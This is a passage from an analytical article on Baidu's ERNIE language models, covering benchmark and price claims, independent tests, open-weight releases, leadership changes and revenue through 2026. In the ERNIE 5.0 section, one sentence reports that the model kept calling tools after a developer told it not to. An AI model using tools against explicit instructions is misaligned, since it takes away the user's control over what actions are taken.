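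ERNIE 4.5 averaged 79.6 across the text benchmarks, against 79.14 for the runner-up. Madan identifies the runner-up as DeepSeek V3, but it may have been GPT-4.5, since Baidu said that ERNIE had surpassed V3 and only "roughly matched" GPT-4.5, in Shen's paraphrase. A lead of less than half a point would fit a rough match. Leaving out one of the Chinese exams could also have erased that lead, if ERNIE's margin on the exam was large enough.

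Baidu published no benchmark results for X1. It said only that the model "delivers performance on par with DeepSeek R1 at only half the price".

### The price claims

Baidu also said that ERNIE 4.5 cost 1% as much as GPT-4.5. Developers pay separately for the tokens they send to a model and the tokens it writes. VentureBeat (2025) gives these list prices per million tokens:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
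| ERNIE 4.5 | $0.55 | $2.20 |
| GPT-4.5 | $75.00 | $150.00 |
| *ERNIE 4.5 as a share of GPT-4.5* | *0.7%* | *1.5%* |
| ERNIE X1 | $0.28 | $1.10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| *ERNIE X1 as a share of R1* | *51%* | *50%* |

The 1% figure is therefore about right. It is exact when the input is three and a half times as long as the output, and closer to 1.5% for a short request that produces a long story. But R1 also cost about 1% as much as GPT-4.5, and almost exactly the same as ERNIE 4.5, so the claim reflects OpenAI's unusually high price for GPT-4.5 more than unusually low pricing by Baidu.

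The claim that X1 is "half the price" of R1 also holds per token. Customers care more about the price per answer, which also depends on how many tokens the model writes while it reasons. In *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models in Chinese-language Contexts*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) later found that X1 Turbo, the next version, wrote about 32 tokens for every token of input, compared with about 31 for R1. On their questions, nearly all of the discount per token would therefore have applied to the price per answer.

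A low price is no evidence of quality, since a company in a price war may sell at a loss. The cheaper model, ERNIE 4.5, could also take in much less text at a time. According to VentureBeat, its limit was 8,000 tokens (roughly 16 pages of a novel), compared with 128,000 (roughly 250 pages) for GPT-4.5.

### The Turbo versions

At the conference on 25 April, Robin Li announced ERNIE 4.5 Turbo and X1 Turbo, and Wang explained the technology. ERNIE 4.5 Turbo cost 80% less than ERNIE 4.5, and X1 Turbo cost half as much as X1. AI Magazine's *Behind Baidu’s New AI Models Focused on Cost and Capability* (2025) reports a new claim that ERNIE 4.5 Turbo cost 0.2% as much as GPT-4.5. At the exchange rate of the time, its price was about 0.15% of GPT-4.5's for input and 0.3% for output.

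Wang's explanation makes the price cut plausible. A model has to process the user's entire input before it writes its first word. Baidu's software began doing this in chunks, which shortened the wait and lowered peak memory use, so the same hardware could serve more requests at once. *百度CTO王海峰:飞桨文心开发者已达2185万* (青山, 2025, 环球网) reports that this and other changes gave ERNIE 4.5 Turbo 8 times the inference throughput and 5.4 times the training throughput of ERNIE 4.5. If hardware were the only cost, an eightfold gain in inference throughput would allow a price cut of up to 87.5%.

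Wang also said that ERNIE 4.5 Turbo performed better than ERNIE 4.5, but Baidu's published averages don't establish this. Turbo averaged 77.68 on multimodal benchmarks, against 72.76 for GPT-4o, according to unwire.hk (2025). The original ERNIE 4.5 had averaged 77.77 in March. GPT-4o's average had also fallen since March, by more than a point, which suggests that Baidu had changed the selection of tests or that OpenAI had changed the model.

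The comparisons made that day also differed in strength. Baidu said that ERNIE 4.5 Turbo matched GPT-4.1 and surpassed GPT-4o in text and image processing, according to The Decoder's *Baidu's new Ernie models are taking on Deepseek and OpenAI with ultra-low* (2025), and unwire.hk reported that X1 Turbo was ahead of R1 overall. The 环球网 article describes both Turbo models as about level (在伯仲之间) with DeepSeek and GPT models on C-Eval, CMMLU, MathVista and MATH-500. That description follows Wang's remarks but isn't attributed to him, so it is unclear whether he made this weaker claim himself.

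### X1.1

Wang presented the next reasoning model, X1.1, at a developer conference on 9 September 2025. According to 經濟通 (2025), he said his team had trained it with "iterative hybrid reinforcement learning" and described two parts of the method.

The hybrid part trains one model on general tasks and agent tasks together, which is meant to improve its performance on both. General tasks include answering a question or writing a summary. Agent tasks require a series of actions, such as finding a document, extracting figures and entering them in a spreadsheet. Training on only one kind can make a model worse at the other, for example by teaching it to call a search tool for questions it could answer without one.

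The iterative part is self-distillation. In ordinary distillation, developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. In self-distillation, the model supplies its own training material:

1. The current model writes many answers to a large set of questions.
2. A program, a reward model or a person selects the best ones.
3. Developers train the model on the selected answers, so that it produces good ones more reliably.
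4. The improved model writes a new set, and the process repeats.

The method depends on selecting answers well, because a false answer that gets through is used in the next round of training. Wang did not describe how his team selected the answers.

He said X1.1 improved on X1 by 34.8% in factuality, 12.5% in following instructions and 9.6% in agent tasks. These are relative gains, given without X1's scores, so a 34.8% rise could mean going from 40 to about 54 or from 60 to about 81.

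In its press release, Baidu (2025) also said that X1.1 surpassed R1-0528, DeepSeek's May update, and performed as well as GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It cited "multiple benchmark results" but gave no scores. *百度宣布文心X1.1深度思考模型上线 事实性比文心X1提升34.8%* (青山, 2025) repeats the claim after an account of Wang's talk but does not attribute it to him. *Baidu launches ERNIE X1.1, claiming to rival OpenAI GPT-5 and Google Gemini* (Chang and Hsiao) attributes it to Baidu. There is good evidence that Wang gave the three gains over X1, but not that he himself claimed parity with GPT-5.

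One later test supports the claim about instructions. SuperCLUE-CPIF measures how well models follow Chinese requests that contain several conditions. BestHub's *How Wenxin X1.1 Tops China’s LLMs on the New SuperCLUE-CPIF Benchmark* reports that X1.1 scored 75.51, the highest of the Chinese models and just ahead of a newer DeepSeek model with 73.98. The account comes from Baidu, and ranking first among Chinese models doesn't show that X1.1 matched GPT-5, which was also tested.

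### Tests by outsiders

Baidu's best result in 2025 came from Fangsheng, a benchmark run by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. In the first-quarter results, announced on 9 April, ERNIE 4.5 ranked first for basic ability and X1 first for reasoning. Baidu Geek Talk's *What Do the Latest AIIA FactTesting Benchmarks Reveal About China’s Large Language* and Baidu Tech Salon's *Release of the 'Fangsheng' Large Model Benchmark Results (Q1 2025)*, both from accounts that belong to Baidu, report these rankings without giving scores, margins or the names of the models that ERNIE beat.

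Institutions led by four government agencies founded the alliance in 2017, according to CSET's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, a study from an American research centre. CSET says the state sometimes uses it to "pick winners" for subsidies, so it isn't a neutral academic tester. Wang chairs a different alliance, a group of 36 companies that Baidu brought together in 2021, according to Table.Media's *Baidu forms AI alliance with DiDi, Huawei and Megvii* (2021). It is unclear whether Baidu had any part in running the Fangsheng test.

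The University of Hong Kong team that had placed ERNIE 4.0 in its top group in 2024 published much more detail. For its 2025 reasoning test, the team gave 36 models questions in Chinese, 90% of them new or extensively adapted. Thirty-eight postgraduates judged the answers for accuracy, logic and conciseness. ByteDance's Doubao came first with 93 points. X1 Turbo came joint eighth with 88.5, close behind DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both 89.5) and GPT-5 in its automatic mode (91.5). This result contradicts Baidu's claim that X1 Turbo led R1, but a one-point margin is too small to settle the matter.

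ERNIE 4.5 Turbo did worse, finishing 22nd with 80.5. GPT-4o scored 84.5, DeepSeek V3 85 and GPT-4.1 86. ERNIE's weakness was basic logic, where it scored 74 to GPT-4o's 87. It beat GPT-4o 87 to 82 on questions about everyday knowledge, school subjects, or practical and moral judgement.

*Evaluation of Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities in Chinese-Language Contexts* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the team's second study, found a wider gap. On questions that a model could answer only by combining a picture with text, ERNIE 4.5 Turbo scored 74 and came 24th of 32. GPT-4o scored 84 and GPT-4.1 scored 90, which contradicts Baidu's claim to have beaten GPT-4o and matched GPT-4.1. Oddly, Llama 3.3 70B scored 76, although Meta released it as a text-only model. The researchers also listed X1 Turbo as unable to process images and left it out, although Wang had said in April that its multimodal abilities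 had improved. They may have had access only to a text version.

The second study also included mathematical olympiad problems, and three former members of olympiad training teams marked the answers. X1 Turbo scored 17 out of 100, compared with 48 for GPT-5 in its thinking mode and 44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even ERNIE 4.5 Turbo scored higher than X1 Turbo, at 24, so Baidu's reasoning training seems to have brought little benefit on the hardest problems.

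*警惕 AI“信口开河”* ("Beware of AI talking nonsense"), by 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues, reports a third test, which measured how well 37 models avoided false statements and answers that departed from the user's instructions. According to the university's announcement, X1 Turbo came joint 14th with 65 points, and GPT-5 in thinking mode came first with 86. On factual accuracy alone, X1 Turbo scored 47, Gemini 2.5 Pro 57 and GPT-5 72.

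None of the three studies included X1.1, so they cannot directly refute the claim of parity, but they show how much Baidu had to improve to reach it. If X1.1 had raised X1 Turbo's factual score by the full 34.8%, it would have scored about 63, ahead of Gemini but still well behind GPT-5. Parity on olympiad mathematics would have required a gain of about 30 points in five months.

### Open weights

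Until the summer of 2025, outsiders could test ERNIE 4.5 only through Baidu's own services, and Madan noted that the chatbot accepted registrations only from Chinese nationals. Artificial Analysis therefore had to estimate its scores. On its index of seven benchmarks, it put ERNIE 4.5 at 46 and X1 at 60, the same scores as DeepSeek's original V3 and R1. By then the May version of R1 had reached 68. Artificial Analysis based its estimates partly on company claims. If it relied on Baidu's statement that X1 equalled R1, the matching score is not independent evidence for that statement.

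On 30 June, Baidu released ten ERNIE 4.5 models with open weights, so anyone with enough hardware could run them. Artificial Analysis then tested the 300-billion-parameter version, and Dataconomy's *ERNIE 4.5 300B A47B* lists the results as of March 2026. The model solved 93.1% of the MATH-500 problems but only 41.3% of the harder problems in the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It scored 39.1% on IFBench, a test of following instructions, and 6.1% on a set of difficult command-line tasks.

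ERNIE 4.5 scored 15 overall on Artificial Analysis's index, below average for open models of similar size that don't use step-by-step reasoning. This score cannot be compared with the earlier estimate of 46, because Artificial Analysis had since added harder tests. The average included newer competitors, which put a model from the previous June at a disadvantage. Still, the results give little support to the idea that ERNIE 4.5 was among the strongest general models on benchmarks other than those Baidu selected.

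On the day Wang presented X1.1, Baidu released another open model, a small reasoning model with 21 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. Baidu offered X1.1 only through its chatbot, app and cloud service.

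## ERNIE under new leadership, November 2025 to December 2026

Baidu previewed ERNIE 5.0 on 13 November 2025 at Baidu World, its annual technology event in Beijing. Robin Li said there that the company would keep investing in more advanced models, as Fan reported in *Baidu unveils new Kunlun chips* (2025). Fan doesn't quote Wang or name the person who introduced the model. Baidu as a company made the comparisons with OpenAI and Google, so we can't credit them to Li or Wang.

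The new model has 2.4 trillion parameters, eight times as many as the 300-billion-parameter version of ERNIE 4.5. Like its predecessor, it is a mixture of experts, and it uses fewer than 72 billion parameters for each token, compared with 47 billion before. The model can therefore store much more knowledge, while the computation per token rises by at most about half.

According to *Baidu's Multimodal Bids*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Baidu said that in its own tests of image and document understanding, ERNIE 5.0 matched or beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Baidu reported top scores for reading text in pictures, answering questions about documents and interpreting charts. It also claimed competitive results on two audio benchmarks but published no figures for them, although it was promoting the model's ability to handle text, images, audio and video together.

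The public leaderboard results were less clear. LMArena ranks models by the votes of visitors, who put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer. Pandaily's *Baidu Establishes Two New Large Model R&D Departments Reporting Directly to CEO* (2025), which cites Baidu, put the preview joint second in the world for text and first in China. The DeepLearning.AI article placed it behind the leaders, including two Chinese models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2 Thinking. Both rankings may have been correct on different days. LMArena gives models the same rank when the votes don't clearly separate them, so a new model with few votes can share a high rank and lose it later.

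A developer also found that ERNIE 5.0 kept calling tools after being told not to, and Baidu acknowledged the fault. According to the article, the model seemed to fall short of expectations, and OpenAI and Google had already moved on to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.

### The reorganisation of November 2025

On 25 November, twelve days after the preview, Baidu announced two new model development departments, both reporting directly to Li. Wu Tian took charge of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which the others build. Jia Lei, the chief architect of Baidu's speech technology, took charge of applied models, which Baidu adapts to particular business uses. Wang remained chief technology officer, chair of the Technical Strategy Committee and head of Baidu Research, according to Pandaily, but he no longer directly controlled ERNIE. Wu had led the 2023 chatbot project with him, so at first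 the main models stayed with someone from the original team.

Baidu was cutting jobs at the same time. TrendForce's *Baidu Reportedly Launches Its Biggest Layoffs in Years* (2025) relays a *South China Morning Post* report that the cuts followed a quarterly loss of 11.2 billion yuan ($1.6 billion), mainly from writing down assets. Revenue had fallen 7% from a year earlier. Total AI revenue had grown 50%, but revenue from AI applications, including ERNIE Bot, only 6%.

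### Who spoke for ERNIE in 2026

Wu presented the full release of ERNIE 5.0 in January 2026. She told China Daily that most multimodal systems use "late fusion", whereas ERNIE 5.0 learned from text, images, audio and video in one network. If a user submits a video of a whistling kettle and asks what is happening, a late-fusion system processes the picture and the sound in separate components, and a model trained mainly on text combines the results. A network trained on all four kinds of data together can learn directly that steam and whistling tend to coincide. This advantage is plausible, but China Daily reports no experiment comparing the two designs. Baidu also employed 835 experts, in fields from finance to philosophy, to guide the training and evaluate the model.

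任 (2026) reports in *转向B端、启用孙天祥，百度AI还剩几张底牌？*, an article for the technology outlet Tech星球, that long-term users praised ERNIE 5.0 for writing and organising documents. Its successor, ERNIE 5.1, was poorly received about four months later. A Baidu insider told 任 that social media filled with complaints that the model had become stupider. Users also objected to advertising in the answers. One who asked about compensation after being hit by a vehicle received a law firm's contact details. A former member of the model team blamed the departure of key staff and repeated reorganisation. These anecdotes don't measure how much the model changed.

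In May, Baidu placed a model committee above the two departments, and it too reported to Li. Sun Tianxiang joined in July, replaced Wu as head of foundation models and took a seat on the committee. Sun, then 29, had led the development of MOSS, an early Chinese open model in the style of ChatGPT, while at Fudan University.

At Baidu World on 12 November 2026, Sun made his first public appearance for the company and introduced a foundation model, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview. Jia presented two applied models, one for search and one for generating expressive video characters, according to 赵广立 (2026), in *百度发布两款应用模型*. The search model answers users, a slower reasoning model evaluates its answers, and Baidu uses the evaluations to improve the search model.

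No public statement by Wang about ERNIE in 2026 has been found, though he may have spoken at technical events that received little coverage. The most recent evidence of his position is a commentary published on 18 August by the business site 亿欧. *李彦宏坐镇，年轻人冲锋，老将离场* (王圆磊, 2026) describes Wang Haifeng as still holding the same three posts with a narrower remit. The named speakers on Baidu's earnings call that day were Li and the heads of the company's mobile, cloud and finance operations.

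### The promise to return to the top tier

During the call, an analyst from JPMorgan asked how Baidu saw ERNIE's position among rival models. Management answered that there had been "attempts and mistakes" but that it was confident of bringing ERNIE back to the first tier of foundation models. IT之家's *百度 2026 Q2 业绩会实录* (2026), a Chinese record of the call, names the speaker for most answers but not this one. The speaker was probably Li, since the model departments report to him. TechNode's *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier* (2026) attributes the promise to management and notes that it is a target Baidu has not yet reached.

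In its answer, management set no deadline and named no benchmark. It also narrowed the goal, saying that no model could lead in everything and that ERNIE would concentrate on the abilities Baidu's own products need, such as judging the quality of search results. Baidu could therefore claim success in search or digital presenters while ERNIE lagged elsewhere. By promising a "return", management also conceded that ERNIE had dropped out of the first tier.

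ERNIE's own app had fallen behind its competitors in number of users. 王圆磊 cites a June 2026 ranking of AI apps in China by the data company QuestMobile. ByteDance's Doubao led with 382 million monthly users, followed by Alibaba's Qwen with 167 million and DeepSeek with 130 million. ERNIE was not in the top ten, and the tenth app had 6.2 million. 任 puts ERNIE's app below 5 million, compared with an estimate of about 13 million a year earlier.

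This ranking counts only standalone apps, so it understates ERNIE's reach. The ERNIE assistant inside Baidu's main app had 360 million monthly users in the first quarter, according to QuestMobile figures that 任 cites. That is close to Doubao's total, but many of these people had opened the app to search and came across the assistant there, so the figure is weak evidence that people prefer ERNIE to other chatbots.

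### ERNIE 5.5

Baidu released ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base with open weights on 5 November 2026, according to 第一财经's *百度开源最新基座模型文心5.5 Flash Base* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) gives the date as 6 November. It calls the release a reversal because Li had repeatedly dismissed open-source AI as a "wealth trap", although Baidu had already open-sourced ERNIE 4.5 in 2025.

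The model has 280 billion parameters and uses 14 billion of them for each token. It is a base model, which means it has only been through pre-training. In Baidu's tests it scored 93.3 on MMLU and 78.4 on the harder MMLU-Pro, ahead of other base models of similar size. It came slightly behind DeepSeek's model on SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy. 智东西's *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026) names only Chinese rivals, so these results are of little use for comparing ERNIE with OpenAI's models. No independent scores for the base model have been found.

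ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, the version that Sun introduced, has had further training for programming, 3D modelling, office work and video production. Unlike ERNIE 5.0, it handles only text, so it makes videos by writing code and calling other tools. Baidu designed it to work quickly through very long tasks, as 周蕾 and 林杰鑫 (2026) explain in *低调追赶的文心，一口气打出了快、省、开源三张牌*:

- **Memory:** When a language model writes a token, it normally consults a stored record of every earlier token, which takes up a lot of memory in a long document. In 37 of the model's 43 layers, each block of 128 earlier tokens shares one compressed record. For a text of a million tokens, such a layer keeps about 7,800 records. The other six layers can still look up individual tokens, so the model can recover details.
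- **Speed:** The last layer guesses several tokens ahead, and the full model then checks the guesses together. When they are right, the model produces several tokens in about the time it would need for one.

Baidu says the result is more than 200 tokens a second for a single user. One outside test, 钛媒体's *实测百度文心5.5 Flash Preview*, supports this. The testers asked for an interactive personality quiz and got a working web page in 137 seconds, at more than 300 tokens a second. They liked the page's design and also got a playable board game in just under 20 minutes. They chose the tasks themselves and ran no blind comparison with other models.

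On eight benchmarks that Baidu selected, the preview ranked first in two and second in four among the models compared. 周蕾 and 林杰鑫 point out that some of the scores came from the vendors themselves. Baidu described the results only as "competitive", a more modest claim than those it made in 2023 and 2025.

The best independent result comes from Code Arena, which ranks models on building websites. 钛媒体 reports that the preview scored 1,668, placing it second among open models and fourth among Chinese ones, behind larger models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. That is strong for a model that uses so few parameters at a time, but it covers a single skill. 爱范儿's *百度正式开源文心 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) reports that Baidu released the preview's weights on 24 November under a licence that permits commercial use. Outsiders can now test it more widely.

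### Explanations for the decline

王圆磊 argues that Li took back control of the models because he was dissatisfied with their commercial return, and that Wang could handle the technical side of his job but was weaker on the business side. The new reporting lines are documented, but Li's dissatisfaction with Wang is the commentator's inference, and the article quotes neither man on it. The appointments only partly fit this theory. A department for applied models suggests a stronger commercial focus, but Li gave the foundation models first to Wang's former co-leader and then to a young researcher.

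Li has given a different account of how Baidu reorganised its work on models. According to 中华网's *李彦宏再谈AI转型的坑* (2026), he said at Baidu World 2026 that Baidu had at first let each business department train its own models, which was inefficient, and had later given the work to a dedicated team. The article gives no date for the change, so he may not have meant the reorganisation of November 2025.

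王圆磊 also argues more broadly that Baidu has leading technology but has failed to turn it into revenue. Baidu's figures seem at first to contradict this. Its AI businesses brought in 40 billion yuan in 2025, nearly a third of total revenue. In the second quarter of 2026 they brought in about 12.6 billion yuan, which was half of what Baidu calls its general business revenue and about 40% of its total revenue. General business revenue leaves out about a fifth of the total.

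But little of this money can be traced to ERNIE. Of the 13.6 billion yuan of AI revenue in the first quarter of 2026, 8.8 billion came from cloud infrastructure, according to 任, and 2.5 billion from applications such as document and storage services. Cloud customers mostly pay for computing power, which they can use to run other companies' models. Shen Dou, the head of Baidu's cloud business, said on the August call that selling access to models was growing fast but still made up a relatively small part of cloud infrastructure revenue.

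AI's share also rose because advertising shrank. Online marketing revenue fell 22% in the first quarter, to 12.6 billion yuan, and net profit fell 55%. Caixin's *Baidu Profit Plunges 42% as AI Push Erodes Core Ad Business* (2026) had already concluded from the previous quarter's results that AI was eroding advertising faster than it created new growth. But in September, Baidu's finance chief, Henry He, said AI could soon match search in profit and cash returns, according to TechNode's *Baidu CFO says AI could soon match search business in profit* (2026). His forecast covered all of Baidu's AI businesses, not just ERNIE.

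The revenue figures therefore support 王圆磊's complaint about weak commercial returns, at least for ERNIE. 王圆磊's other claim, that the technology was leading, is harder to accept for the models. The University of Hong Kong's tests in 2025 had already ranked ERNIE 4.5 Turbo well below the top models, so model quality was probably part of the problem.

Critics also use a Chinese saying about getting up early but arriving late at the market. It fits, since Baidu launched its chatbot before its large Chinese rivals and then lost users to them. 任 offers several reasons. Baidu ran overlapping assistants under so many names that one employee could not keep track of them, and it merged the web versions only in June 2026. It also started charging for ERNIE Bot early and then changed course, which annoyed paying customers. It put its effort into the assistant inside its search app, and staff joked that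 ERNIE had become a plugin for search.

One industry insider told 任 that this last decision was the best available, because a successful separate chatbot would have drawn people away from Baidu's search engine. Competing with Doubao would also have been expensive. The broker Guolian Minsheng Securities estimated that Doubao's free service cost at least 132 million yuan a day. That is about 48 billion yuan a year, more than all of Baidu's AI revenue in 2025.
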